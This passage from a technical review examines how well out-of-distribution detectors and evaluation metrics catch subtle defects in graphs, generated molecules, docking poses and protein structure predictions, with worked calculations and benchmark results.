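It is hard to change how two parts of a photograph fit together without also changing local detail that a detector could react to. In a graph, an experimenter can choose exactly which nodes are linked without changing the nodes. Graph experiments therefore come closer than the photograph experiments to semantic corruption, where familiar parts are wrongly arranged.

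### Single nodes, whole graphs and averaging

Node-level detectors score single nodes inside a larger graph, such as one payment in a network of accounts and devices. Graph-level detectors give one score to an entire graph, such as a molecule. Checking a graph generator's output is a graph-level task, but node-level experiments help explain it because they show what happens to a local change when a neural network mixes it with its surroundings.

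In their survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, Cai, Jiang and colleagues (2025) identify two steps that can hide an abnormality. Message passing mixes information from an abnormal node with information from neighbours that may be normal, and pooling may preserve only the patterns that help to classify the graph.

Four nodes are enough to show how average pooling can hide a change in a graph's links. Two nodes have the value +1 and two have −1. In graph A, each node is linked to the other node with the same value. In graph B, each +1 is linked to a different −1. If a layer replaces each node's value with the average of its own value and its neighbour's, the values become 1, 1, −1 and −1 in A and all become 0 in B. The node values still differ between the graphs, but their mean is 0 in both, so average pooling removes the difference. Pooling preserves the difference if the network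 first sets negative values to zero, because the mean is then 0.5 for A and 0 for B.

Unlike with decalin and bicyclopentyl, which no message-passing network can distinguish, the outcome here depends on the network's weights, and therefore on its training.

### A benchmark that changes one thing at a time

The current version of the survey by Cai and colleagues includes a synthetic benchmark for node-level detection. Each graph has 1,200 nodes in three classes of equal size, and each node has 16 features and 12 links on average. The features are the sum of three parts:

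- a class prototype, which is a vector of length 3 in a direction specific to the class;
- a hidden role of +1 or −1, which has nothing to do with the class and moves the features one unit forwards or backwards along another direction;
- random noise with variance 4 along one direction and 1 along all the others.

Three settings control who links to whom. A node has on average about two neighbours of its own class in the "heterophilic" setting, four in the neutral one and eight in the "homophilic" one. For each setting, Cai and colleagues generated ten independent datasets with separate graphs for training, validation and calibration. In the test graphs for their main results, they picked half the nodes at random and changed them in one of four ways, always at the strongest level they had defined:

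| Change | What differs | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | The noisiest direction, rotated by 45° | All links, the length of each feature vector, the information about the class |
| Structural | Which nodes are linked | All node features, the number of links per node, the number of links between each pair of classes |
| New class | The class prototype, rotated by 60° towards an unused direction | All links and the distribution of the noise |
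| Combined | The feature and structural changes together | The number of links per node and between each pair of classes |

The structural change is the most relevant to semantic corruption. It works by swapping links:

1. Take two links, a–b and c–d, and propose replacing them with a–d and c–b. Each of the four nodes loses one link and gains one, so every node keeps the same number of neighbours.
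2. Discard the proposal if it would alter the number of links between any two classes, the number between changed and unchanged nodes, or the graph's connected components. If b and d belong to the same class and are both changed nodes, for example, the first two counts can't alter.
3. Compute a total T for the graph before and after the swap. Every link that touches a changed node adds 1 if it joins equal roles and subtracts 1 if it joins opposite ones.
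4. Accept the swap if T doesn't fall. If T falls by Δ, accept it with probability exp(−λΔ), where λ is 1 at the strongest level.
5. Repeat this for five times as many attempts as the graph has links, or about 36,000.

Suppose a and d have role +1, b and c have role −1, and all four are changed nodes. The two original links join nodes with opposite roles and together contribute −2 to T. The swap replaces them with two links between nodes with the same role, which together contribute +2, so the procedure accepts it. It would accept the reverse swap only 1.8% of the time. The changed nodes therefore end up linked mostly to nodes that share their role, although no node's own features have changed.

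### What the detectors found

Cai and colleagues tested MSP, energy and six detectors designed for graphs, some of which estimate the density of normal nodes or train on artificial outliers. For the feature, structural and combined changes, every average AUROC was between 48.9% and 51.5%. The FPR95 was about 94% to 96%, no better than a random ranking.

The detectors did somewhat better on new classes, with AUROCs from 45.1% to 63.6%, but still accepted between 87.6% and 96.9% of the changed nodes. Accurate classification didn't help much. In the homophilic setting, one classifier labeled 98.4% of the normal nodes correctly, yet its MSP and energy scores reached AUROCs of only 61.0% and 60.8%.

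Cai and colleagues compared these detectors with two simple statistics, D1 and D2, that need no neural network. D1 closely resembles the Mahalanobis score but uses the nodes' original features instead of a network's. It reached about 80% on new classes in all three settings. D2 takes the average inner product between a node's features and those of its neighbours, and flags values that are unusually high or low. Although D2 measures agreement between neighbours, it stayed near chance on the structural change.

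Averaging over neighbours is one likely reason D1 beat the trained networks on new classes. Rotating a prototype of length 3 by 60° moves it by 3 units, or three standard deviations of the noise. If a network averages a changed node with 12 unchanged neighbours of the same original class, the shift shrinks to 3/13, or 0.23, while the standard deviation of the noise shrinks only to 1/√13, or 0.28. The shift is then only 0.83 standard deviations. Measured along the direction of the change, the best possible AUROC falls from 98% to 72%.

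### How detectable were the changes?

An AUROC of 50% can mean that a detector missed an obvious signal or that there was hardly any signal to find. Cai and colleagues define three reference scores that use knowledge of how the generator works and so could help distinguish these cases: a likelihood ratio for the feature change, a projection onto the new class directions, and a neighbourhood statistic that uses the hidden roles. They give no results for these scores, but the formulas allow some estimates.

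For the feature change, let a and b be a node's noise along the two directions involved in the rotation. The likelihood ratio, which no other score can beat, ranks nodes by −a² + 2ab + b². Subtract the score of a random unchanged node from that of a random changed one. The result is distributed like 4.70X − 1.70Y, where X and Y are independent exponential variables with the same mean. The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

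AUROC = 4.70 / (4.70 + 1.70) ≈ 73%

The eight detectors therefore missed a real signal, but even the best possible detector would have misranked more than a quarter of the pairs. D1's score depends on all 16 features, and a similar calculation shows that it would rank only about 55% of the pairs correctly.

The new-class result agrees with the earlier calculation about dilution. The shift of three standard deviations adds 9 to the mean squared distance. The variance of the squared distance is about 32 for normal nodes and 68 for changed ones, so the predicted AUROC is Φ(9/√100), or 82%, close to the 80% that D1 achieved. In the earlier calculation, which used 2,048 features instead of 16, the same shift gave 54%.

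D2's failure on the structural change is little evidence of how hard the change is to detect. The inner product between two neighbours includes the product of their roles, so the rewiring raises it. But even if every link that touches a changed node joined equal roles, D2's average would rise by only 1 for changed nodes and by about 0.5 for unchanged ones, because half of the unchanged nodes' neighbours are changed. The average varies between normal nodes with a standard deviation of about 3, mainly because of noise and the mix of classes nearby. D2 also flags low values as readily as high ones, which cancels most of the effect of a small upward shift. Its expected AUROC is about 51% even in this extreme case. A score based only on roles could do much better, but it would have to be designed for exactly this change.

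The feature and structural changes also leave every node's class unchanged, so the near-chance results for MSP and energy are unsurprising. These results are still relevant because a wrongly connected molecule may also belong to the class a network predicts for it.

The benchmark is only indirect evidence about ODIN, which Cai and colleagues didn't test. It also changes nodes using a formula and a swapping procedure, whereas defects from a learned graph generator may disturb features, link counts and class patterns together, which would make them easier to detect than this rewiring.

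### Passing scores between neighbours

GNNSafe, one of the eight detectors, was among the first designed for nodes in a graph. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Graph Neural Networks*, start from the energy of each node's logits, then repeatedly combine it with the energies of its neighbours:

new energy = α × own energy + (1 − α) × average energy of the neighbours

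α is a constant between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, a node with energy −2 whose neighbours average −6 moves to −4 and looks more normal. The method assumes that linked nodes tend to come from the same distribution. Wu and colleagues also prove that training a classifier tends to lower the energy of normal nodes. The proof doesn't set a lower limit on the energy of abnormal nodes, and a rewired node with unchanged logits keeps the same low energy.

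Whether passing scores along helps depends on where the abnormal nodes are. In the benchmark of Cai and colleagues, they are scattered at random, so a changed node has about as many unchanged neighbours as changed ones. Passing scores along lowered the AUROC on new classes from 59.9% to 57.5% in the neutral setting. *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) tested the opposite arrangement using data from the streaming service Twitch, where the abnormal nodes form separate graphs and have only abnormal neighbours. There the same step raised the AUROC from 51.2% to 66.8%. A small defect inside an otherwise sound graph is more like the scattered case, since most of its neighbours are normal.

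Yang and colleagues also tested ODIN and Mahalanobis. The AUROCs below are for Cora, a citation network. The last column is their own method, NODESAFE, which adds two penalties during training to stop extreme energies from spreading to neighbours:

| Change to Cora | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | Energy | GNNSafe | NODESAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered structure | 70.9% | 49.9% | 46.7% | 71.7% | 87.5% | 94.1% |
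| Interpolated features | 85.4% | 49.9% | 49.9% | 86.2% | 93.4% | 95.3% |
| Classes left out of training | 91.4% | 49.8% | 67.6% | 91.4% | 92.8% | 93.8% |

These results show that logits can carry a strong signal about a structural change. However, that change may differ from the rewiring of Cai and colleagues, which preserves the number of neighbours and the links between classes. A change that alters either can affect the logits much more easily.

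ODIN's FPR95 was exactly 100% in all nine tests across Cora and two other citation datasets. This would happen if ODIN gave all nodes nearly identical scores, because a threshold that accepts 95% of normal nodes would then accept everything. The AUROC would also be near 50%. A numerical problem or a poor choice of settings could be responsible, so these figures are weak evidence that ODIN itself can't detect such changes.

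### Detectors that look at larger pieces of a graph

At the graph level, several methods try to preserve the structural information that ordinary pooling loses. SGOOD, by Ding, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *SGOOD*, encodes each graph twice:

1. A standard algorithm for finding communities divides the graph into connected groups of nodes that don't overlap.
2. A message-passing network computes a vector for every node of the original graph.
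3. Pooling within each group gives one vector per group.
4. A second network treats the groups as the nodes of a smaller "super graph", with a link wherever the original graph has a link between two groups.
5. The detector joins the vectors of the original graph and the super graph and computes their Mahalanobis distance from the training classes.

The method selects groups without regard to their usefulness in classification, so they can preserve patterns that a classifier would ignore. A contrastive training step also teaches the network to give similar vectors to altered copies of the same graph. The alterations drop or replace whole groups, because deleting single nodes or links might destroy a meaningful structure.

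Ding and colleagues prove that SGOOD can separate some graphs that the WL test can't, if the network has enough layers and its pooling functions always give different inputs different outputs. For the two triangles, the grouping algorithm finds two groups with no link between them. It treats a six-node ring as either one group or a loop of linked groups, so the second network receives a different input for each graph.

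Their experiments include ODIN and the ordinary Mahalanobis score. In four datasets, the abnormal graphs came from classes absent from training:

| AUROC | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis | GOOD-D | SGOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENZYMES (proteins) | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 74.4% |
| IMDB-M (social networks) | 42.8% | 40.1% | 69.3% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| IMDB-B (social networks) | 58.1% | 58.3% | 76.8% | 52.6% | 80.4% |
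| REDDIT-12K (social networks) | 50.6% | 51.7% | 72.7% | 56.1% | 75.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the Mahalanobis and SGOOD columns, because both use the same kind of distance. SGOOD's new features and training add 2.3 to 9.6 points. Ding and colleagues describe the gain on IMDB-M as 9.58 points over the runner-up, but another method in their table, AAGOD, reached 70.8% there, so the lead is 8.1 points. SGOOD accepted between 45% and 81% of the abnormal graphs at the 95% threshold.

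In four more datasets, all of molecules, the abnormal examples had an unfamiliar scaffold (the molecule's core framework) or came from data on a different protein target. ODIN's AUROC was between 45.5% and 54.8%, compared with 53.8% to 73.8% for Mahalanobis. This is more direct evidence of weakness in ODIN than the node-level tests, since nothing in these figures suggests tied scores, although an unfamiliar scaffold doesn't make a molecule defective.

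Ding and colleagues also found that in four of the six datasets they checked, more than 44% of the abnormal graphs contained a piece that never occurred in the normal ones. SGOOD is well suited to finding such pieces, but the results don't establish how well it would do if every piece were familiar and only the links between them were wrong.

GOOD-D, the fourth method in the table, needs no class labels. According to Cai and colleagues, it learns from normal graphs how several views of the same graph agree at the level of nodes, whole graphs and groups of graphs, and it flags a graph when the views disagree. A defect that affects one view more than another could therefore make them disagree, even if each view looks ordinary on its own. In Ding and colleagues' tests, however, GOOD-D did worse than the plain Mahalanobis score on all four datasets in the table.

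SpectralGap computes the gap between the two largest eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix, the matrix of link counts minus the matrix of links. It then subtracts from the node features a component along the eigenvector of the second-largest eigenvalue, scaled by that gap. Later layers use the adjusted features, and the step adds no trainable parameters.

The spectral gap separates the two triangles from the ring of six nodes. The ring's eigenvalues are 0, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 4, so its gap is 1. The two triangles' eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so their gap is 0. But SpectralGap doesn't use the gap on its own. If all nodes are identical, a message-passing network gives them identical features, which have no component along the eigenvector SpectralGap uses because its entries add up to zero. SpectralGap then subtracts nothing from either graph, and the network still can't distinguish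 them.

### UB-GOLD and contrasts between whole datasets

The broadest comparison of graph-level methods is UB-GOLD, a benchmark that Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Unifying Unsupervised Graph-Level Anomaly Detection and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It compares 18 methods on 35 datasets, none of which require class labels for the normal graphs. The datasets fall into four types:

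| Type | Number of datasets | What counts as abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Natural anomalies | 4 | Molecules with unexpected biological activity |
| Held-out classes | 11 | Graphs from a class absent from training |
| Different datasets | 10 | Graphs from a second collection in the same field |
| Shifts within a dataset | 10 | Graphs of a different size, scaffold or protein target |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best methods perform excellently across tasks, which seems at odds with the near-chance results on rewired nodes, but their results vary a great deal. GOOD-D reached an AUROC of about 99% when the normal molecules came from the AIDS collection and the abnormal ones from DHFR, but only about 64% with proteins from the ENZYMES and PROTEINS collections. They also found that graphs close to the normal distribution were harder to detect than distant ones, and that most methods got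 worse when abnormal graphs contaminated the training data.

Whole datasets are easier to tell apart because they can differ in many ways at once. Two collections of molecules may differ in size, types of atom, typical rings and the purpose for which chemists assembled them. Suppose ten independent features each differ by one standard deviation. One feature alone gives an AUROC of 76%, but an optimal combination of all ten gives 99%. A detector can therefore miss several features and still separate the datasets well. A single wrong connection in an otherwise normal molecule provides no such redundancy.

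A detector can also miss a difference that its features represent. UB-GOLD includes a method that counts the patterns found by the WL colouring procedure and passes the counts to a conventional outlier detector. On the AIDS and DHFR molecules, where GOOD-D was almost perfect, one version of this method had an AUROC of about 52%. The counts can distinguish a great many molecules, but the outlier detector must still give enough weight to the counts that matter.

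Wang and colleagues tuned each method's settings on the test graphs to estimate the upper limit of its performance. In practice, nobody can tune a detector this way without examples of the defects. Some test sets are also very small. One of the four with natural anomalies contains only ten abnormal molecules, so the score of one of them can move the AUROC by up to ten points.

UB-GOLD tests neither ODIN nor the classifier-based Mahalanobis score, so its successes don't contradict the weak results for those two. It shows that detectors trained to find unfamiliar graphs can find many of them. But all the abnormal graphs in its 35 datasets are real molecules, proteins or social networks that differ from the training data, and none of the datasets was built from graphs that break a rule for their type.

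## Tests on generated graphs and molecules

Generated graphs often break explicit rules. For example, a generator may split a network into two disconnected pieces or give a carbon atom five bonds. A short program can check such rules exactly, which is rarely possible for images. Researchers also compare whole sets of generated and real graphs, partly because people can't judge most graphs by eye.

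### Comparing sets of graphs

The standard comparison first turns each graph into a descriptor, usually a histogram. Four are common:

- **Degree:** how many nodes have one link, two links, three links and so on.
- **Clustering:** for each node, the share of pairs of its neighbours that are linked to each other.
- **Orbits:** how often nodes occupy each position in small connected patterns, usually of four nodes.
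- **Spectrum:** the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix, which depend on the structure of the entire graph.

The second step compares the two sets of descriptors using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the distance that CMMD applies to images. MMD² adds the average similarities within the two sets and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. The kernel k measures the similarity of two descriptors and is often Gaussian, k = exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the descriptors and σ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance.

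The choice of σ can decide which generator wins. Suppose the descriptor is a single number, the average clustering, and it is 0 for every real graph. Half of generator P's graphs also have 0, but the other half have 1. All of generator Q's graphs have 0.4. Lower values of MMD² are better:

| | MMD² at σ = 1 | MMD² at σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Generator P | 0.197 | 0.500 |
| Generator Q | 0.154 | 1.999 |

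At σ = 1 the result depends mainly on the averages, which favours Q. Lowering σ to 0.1 favours P, because a graph then counts as similar only if it nearly matches a real one.

O'Bray, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models*, found such reversals with real generators. They compared GraphRNN, GRAN and Graph Score Matching, whose developers had each used a different kernel. In one comparison, changing only the kernel changed which model ranked first. In another, any of the three could rank first, depending on σ and the number of histogram bins. They also proved that one popular kernel, based on the total variation distance, doesn't meet the mathematical requirements for MMD.

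### Damaging graphs on purpose

O'Bray and colleagues tested MMD itself by damaging sets of graphs by increasing amounts. They added links, removed links, rewired links or added new connected nodes, and checked whether the MMD from the original set grew. It usually did with well-chosen settings, but with many others it stayed almost constant until the damage was extreme, and in some cases it fell as the damage increased. Clustering was especially unreliable. It can't distinguish a fully connected graph from several separate groups that are each fully connected, because in both, every node's neighbours are all linked to each other.

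MMD also has no natural scale, so O'Bray and colleagues recommended reporting the MMD between the training and test graphs alongside the generator's. For its score, *Flowette* (2026) divides the generator's MMD² by the training set's, so a ratio of 1 means that the generated graphs are as close to the test graphs as the training graphs are.

Thompson, Knyazev and colleagues (2022), in *On Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models*, ran a similar experiment with more measures, including distances between the features of message-passing networks. They reduced realism by rewiring links and by replacing real graphs with random ones of similar size and density. They reduced variety by replacing groups of similar graphs with copies of one member, or by deleting whole groups. The table gives the average rank correlation between each measure and the amount of damage, where 1 is ideal. The last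 three measures use networks with random, untrained weights.

| Measure | Realism | Variety |
|---|---|---|
| Degree MMD | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Clustering MMD | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Orbit MMD | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| Fréchet distance, network features | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Precision, network features | 0.82 | −0.25 |
| MMD with a Gaussian kernel, network features | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Training the networks made little difference. For the Gaussian MMD, the average over both kinds of test was 0.96 with random networks and 0.97 with trained ones. These results don't establish that the measures detect subtle defects. A rank correlation of 1 means only that a measure rises steadily as the damage goes from none to total, and the measure could still be insensitive to one wrong link per graph. The rewiring also changed how many links nodes had, which is what the degree histogram records.

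Link swaps like those in Cai and colleagues' benchmark are a harder test, because every node keeps its number of links and the degree histogram therefore can't reveal the change. *PolyGraph Discrepancy* (Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues, 2025) applied unrestricted swaps to whole graphs and found that the MMDs based on degrees and on random-network features detected them poorly.

### PolyGraph Discrepancy

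Krimmel and colleagues propose a replacement for MMD called PolyGraph Discrepancy (PGD). It trains a classifier to distinguish real graphs from generated ones:

1. Compute six descriptors for every graph: degree, clustering, spectrum, orbits of four nodes, orbits of five nodes, and the features of a random message-passing network.
2. Split the real and generated graphs into two halves. On the first half, train a classifier for each descriptor using TabPFN, an existing model for tables of data.
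3. Choose the descriptor that separates real from generated graphs best in cross-validation on that half.
4. Retrain on the first half with that descriptor and measure the classifier's performance on the second.

If D(x) is the classifier's probability that graph x is real, the score is the square root of

1 + ½ · average of log₂ D(x) over real graphs + ½ · average of log₂(1 − D(x)) over generated graphs

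The score is 0 when the classifier can't separate the sets and gives every graph a probability of ½, and 1 when it separates them perfectly. It estimates a lower bound on the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard distance between distributions that needs no σ. Unlike MMD values, the scores can therefore be compared across descriptors.

Krimmel and colleagues then varied the number of denoising steps in DiGress, a diffusion model for graphs. PGD correlated with the share of valid graphs, meaning those that obeyed the dataset's rules, with a strength of 0.99, compared with 0.71 to 0.83 for the MMDs. But during training on "lobster" graphs, a type of tree, clustering MMD tracked validity about as well as PGD did.

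They also built versions of common benchmarks with 4,096 graphs, because the usual 20 to 40 test graphs are too few for reliable MMD estimates. PGD needs about 256 graphs for a stable value. Its classifier also can't use a difference that none of the descriptors records.

Romano, Grassia and Mangioni (2025), in *Beyond MMD*, also replace MMD with a classifier, but theirs learns to recognise which domain a graph comes from. They found that GRAN and another generator, EDGE, reproduced some structural properties but often lost the characteristics that distinguish one domain from another.

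### A matching set can contain invalid graphs

All these measures score a set as a whole, so a generated set can match the reference set even when its members are wrong. Suppose every valid graph has exactly one ring, but half the generated graphs have none and the other half have two. Both sets average one ring. O'Bray and colleagues list the linear kernel among the valid options for MMD. With that kernel, MMD compares only averages, so it equals zero even though every generated graph is invalid.

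A Gaussian kernel would detect that error, but no kernel can recover information that the descriptor lacks. Suppose each real graph is a ring of 12 nodes and each generated graph is two separate rings of six. In both, every node has two links, no node's neighbours are linked to each other, and the four-node patterns are the same. The degree, clustering and orbit MMDs are therefore all zero. Features from an ordinary message-passing network also match, for the same reason as in the earlier example of two triangles and a ring of six. The spectra differ, however, and a simple check for connectedness rejects every generated graph.

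As with FID, rare defects have little effect on MMD. If a share p of the generated graphs is defective and the rest follow the real distribution exactly, then

MMD² = p² × (MMD² between defective and real graphs)

With a Gaussian kernel, MMD² cannot exceed 2, so if 5% of the graphs are defective, it is at most 0.05² × 2 = 0.005. The usual estimate of MMD² includes each graph's similarity to itself, so it averages 0.025 for two samples of 40 sound graphs each, if the average similarity between different graphs is 0.5. An unbiased estimator removes this excess, but Krimmel and colleagues found that its variance at such sample sizes still made comparisons unreliable.

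PGD is more sensitive in this example. If its descriptors separate the 5% of defective graphs perfectly, the Jensen-Shannon distance is 0.16. The classifier also gives each graph a probability of being real, but a sound generated graph may score as low as a defective one.

### The Fréchet ChemNet Distance

*Fréchet ChemNet Distance* (Preuer, Renz and colleagues, 2018) introduced the FCD, a popular set-level measure for molecules. The FCD uses the same formula as FID but takes its features from ChemNet, a network trained to predict the results of about 6,000 tests of biological activity. ChemNet takes each molecule as text in a notation called SMILES, in which "CC" is ethane.

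Preuer and colleagues simulated five faulty generators by selecting 5,000 real molecules with a particular bias:

| Bias in the selected molecules | Simpler scores that clearly responded |
|---|---|
| Low druglikeness, a combination of properties such as solubility | Druglikeness |
| High logP, a preference for fat over water | logP, druglikeness |
| Low synthetic accessibility score | Synthetic accessibility |
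| Little variety | Internal diversity |
| Activity against one protein, a kinase | None |

FCD responded to all five groups of molecules. A Fréchet distance based on chemical fingerprints, which record the small groups of atoms in a molecule, also responded to all five, but its differences were less pronounced. Preuer and colleagues describe the third group as difficult to synthesise, but on the usual scale a low score means a molecule is easy to make.

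The experiment provides little evidence about semantic corruption. The selected molecules were all real and all had the bias, so these were large shifts between sets of sound molecules. Like FID, FCD scores only whole sets, and small samples inflate its score. Comparing 500 real molecules with a reference set of 200,000 gave an FCD of 4.41, while 5,000 molecules gave 0.42. Researchers still use FCD, for example on small organic molecules in *Graph Generation with Spectral Geodesic Flow Matching* (2025).

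### What rule checks guarantee

Rule checks examine one graph at a time, and validity is the share of generated graphs that pass them. *GGBall* (2025) gives valency, the number of bonds each atom can form, as an example of a rule. Papers often also report uniqueness, the share of valid graphs that are distinct, and novelty, the share absent from the training set.

The rules depend on the dataset. For planar graphs, *Graph Generation with Spectral Geodesic Flow Matching* requires each graph to be connected and drawable without crossing links. For graphs made of communities, it requires two to five communities with 20 to 40 nodes each, and estimated link probabilities consistent with the original settings. The planar check is exact, but the community check involves statistical estimates and can be wrong.

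An exact check catches every graph that breaks its rule and never rejects one that obeys it, even when a neural network cannot distinguish the two. But it guarantees only that the rule holds. Preuer and colleagues point out that a generator can maximise chemical validity by producing only simple molecules such as "CC" and "CCC". Bicyclopentyl also passes every valency check, even if the generator should have produced decalin.

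Krimmel and colleagues' results for planar graphs show how validity and similarity to real graphs can diverge:

| Generator | Graphs that are valid, unique and new | PGD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| ESGG | 93.9% | 0.477 |
| AutoGraph | 85.7% | 0.341 |
| DiGress | 79.6% | 0.467 |
| GRAN | 3.1% | 0.995 |

ESGG's graphs break the rules least often, but they are easier to distinguish from real graphs than AutoGraph's are. The rate of invalid outputs and the distance from real data can also disagree because of how they are computed. The molecular version of PGD first discards chemically invalid molecules, because its descriptors only work on valid ones, and FCD does something similar. A model can therefore get a good distance while producing many invalid molecules, so neither measure is sufficient on its own.

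Many kinds of graphs have no complete set of rules for validity. *Beyond Flat Walks* (2026) counts a generated protein graph as valid if it is connected and has at least one link, so two linked nodes would pass. Krimmel and colleagues report no validity score for proteins and note that validity "is not always defined". Social networks have a similar problem, because an arrangement of friendships can be very unlikely without breaking any rule.

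### Physical checks on molecular poses

A molecule can have the right atoms and bonds but an impossible shape. This matters in docking, the task of predicting how a small molecule (a ligand) sits inside a protein. The usual test is whether the predicted atoms lie within 2 ångströms (Å) of their true positions on average, using a root-mean-square distance. Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, added 18 checks in three groups:

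- **Chemistry:** whether the molecule is chemically valid and has the same formula, bonds and stereochemistry as the true ligand.
- **Shape:** whether bond lengths and angles are plausible, aromatic rings are flat and the energy is not extreme.
- **Surroundings:** whether the ligand overlaps the protein or other nearby molecules.

They applied the checks to predictions for 85 well-known complexes of a protein and a ligand. Gold and AutoDock Vina are conventional docking programs, while the other three use deep learning:

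| Method | Within 2 Å | Within 2 Å and passing every check |
|---|---|---|
| Gold | 67% | 64% |
| AutoDock Vina | 58% | 56% |
| DiffDock | 72% | 47% |
| Uni-Mol | 45% | 12% |
| TankBind | 59% | 5.9% |

DiffDock ranked first by distance alone but third when predictions also had to pass the checks. TankBind's predictions were usually close enough, but nearly all of them failed at least one check, often because the stereochemistry was wrong. A score based on average distance can easily miss such an error because the error may affect only a few atoms.

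The checks also have limits. Buttenschoen and colleagues set the thresholds loosely so that nearly all experimental structures would pass. A bond may be up to 25% shorter than the lower limit for its type or 25% longer than the upper one. A physically valid pose can also be in the wrong place. On 308 newer complexes, DiffDock produced more physically valid poses than the other deep-learning methods, but few were within 2 Å of the correct position. The first group of checks also needs the true ligand for comparison, which is available in docking, where the molecule is an input, but not when a model generates a new one.

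Accuracy has improved since these 2023 results. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) cites a result of about 81% within 2 Å for AlphaFold 3 on a later version of the newer set, compared with 38% for DiffDock. AlphaFold 3 is a co-folding model, which predicts the protein and ligand structures together.

### Altered binding sites and confidence

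Masters and colleagues tested whether such models respond when the reason for binding disappears. They used AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 to predict how ATP, a molecule that carries energy in cells, binds to the protein CDK2. Then they replaced the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch ATP in one of three ways:

1. With glycine, which has almost no side chain, to remove most of the contacts.
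2. With phenylalanine, which is bulky and repels water, to fill the pocket.
3. With amino acids as different as possible in size and polarity.

With glycine, all four models kept ATP in essentially the same position. With phenylalanine, some models moved ATP, but the predictions were still biased towards the original pocket, and several contained overlapping atoms. With dissimilar amino acids, the models again left ATP in the pocket. CDK2 was in the models' training data, but memorising that complex can't fully explain the results, because three of the four models also kept the ligand close to its original position after every alteration to MEK1, a protein that was not in the training data.

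In physical simulations of CDK2, the probability that ATP stayed bound was 0.61 for the natural protein, 0.42 with glycine and 0.00 with either of the other replacements. These results suggest that predicting an unchanged pose was defensible for glycine but wrong for the other two.

Masters and colleagues repeated the alterations on 285 complexes using only AlphaFold 3. Under each alteration, more than half of the ligands it had first placed correctly stayed in the same position. Among complexes with a confidence score above 80 out of 100, it kept the original pose in 42% to 52% of cases, depending on the alteration, compared with 78% when the site was intact. The share of unchanged poses hardly depended on confidence. The alterations therefore changed some poses, but a high score didn't reliably identify the cases where the model had adapted to the new site. Masters and colleagues suggest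 that the models rely on related proteins from databases, and a search probably finds the same relatives after a few amino acids change.

This confidence score comes from a separate part of the model that learns to predict how accurate the structure is. It does not use class probabilities, as ODIN does, or distances from the features of training examples, as Mahalanobis does. The experiments did not test either detector, so the results apply to them only by analogy. The results do show that a network's confidence in a structured output can stay high when the output violates basic physics.

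*Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* (Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick, 2026) reports a larger experiment on how quickly confidence falls. It made disruptive changes to 200 proteins, such as replacing small water-repelling amino acids with large polar ones. AlphaFold 3's average ranking score was 0.73 with 5% of the amino acids changed and 0.62 with 20% changed, which is still above the usual threshold of 0.6 for high confidence. Deleting amino acids lowered the average more, from 0.76 with 1% deleted to 0.48 with 10% deleted.

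AlphaFold 3's predicted structures changed slowly too. Even with 40% of the amino acids replaced, its predictions for single-chain proteins kept the same overall fold on average. ESMFold, which doesn't use alignments of related proteins, changed its predictions after far fewer replacements. Feldman and colleagues compared each prediction with the same model's prediction for the original protein, so most of the results don't establish what the altered proteins would really look like. Their test of 15 proteins known to switch between folds is more informative, because they changed the parts that experiments had linked to switching. AlphaFold 3 usually predicted the original fold for these proteins as well, and its confidence stayed high until about 40% of the amino acids had changed.

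## Detectors that use a generative model's likelihood or reconstruction

Detectors based on generative models are meant to respond to details that a classifier ignores. A classifier can recognise a hand without counting its fingers, but generating hands well requires a model to capture roughly how many fingers they have. These detectors also don't need class labels. Some score an object by its likelihood, the probability (or, for continuous data, the probability density) that the model assigns to it. Others have the model reproduce the object and use the reconstruction error, the difference between the original and the copy.

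### Low-level detail dominates the likelihood

Likelihood can fail badly even when the abnormal images look nothing like the normal ones. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained a normalising flow on CIFAR-10. A flow turns noise into images through reversible steps, so the density of any image can be computed. When they used low likelihood to detect images of house numbers as abnormal, the AUROC was only 10.5%. This means that if one house number and one CIFAR-10 photograph are picked at random, the flow gives the house number the higher likelihood about nine times out of ten. When they swapped the two datasets, the AUROC was 98.0%.

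The difference is related to how simple the images are. The flow gave its highest likelihoods to images with plain backgrounds, and house numbers are simpler than most photographs of animals and vehicles. Degradations show the same pattern. Likelihood detected Gaussian noise perfectly, but its AUROC was 26% for blur from poor focus and 19% for low contrast, so it tended to be higher for those damaged photographs than for the originals.

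One proposed correction accounts for how far PNG can compress the image. In Bomatter and colleagues' tests, the correction raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers to 78.2%. But with celebrity faces as the normal data, it lowered the AUROC for house numbers from 17.9% to 7.7%.

A rough calculation shows why an extra finger would change the log-likelihood little compared with the variation between normal images. A 32 × 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. Suppose differences in background make the average log-likelihood per number vary between normal images with a standard deviation of 0.1. The total log-likelihood then has a standard deviation of 307. If the model assigns a six-fingered hand a probability a million times lower than the same hand with five fingers, the log-likelihood falls by ln(1,000,000), or 13.8. The AUROC is Φ(13.8/(307 × √2)), or about 51%.

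The difference is even smaller if the model is the generator that produced the hand, because a generator that often makes a certain mistake must assign it substantial probability. If a tenth of its hands have six fingers and these are otherwise as varied as the rest, their density is about one ninth that of the other hands, which lowers the log-likelihood by only 2.2.

### The most probable point is not typical

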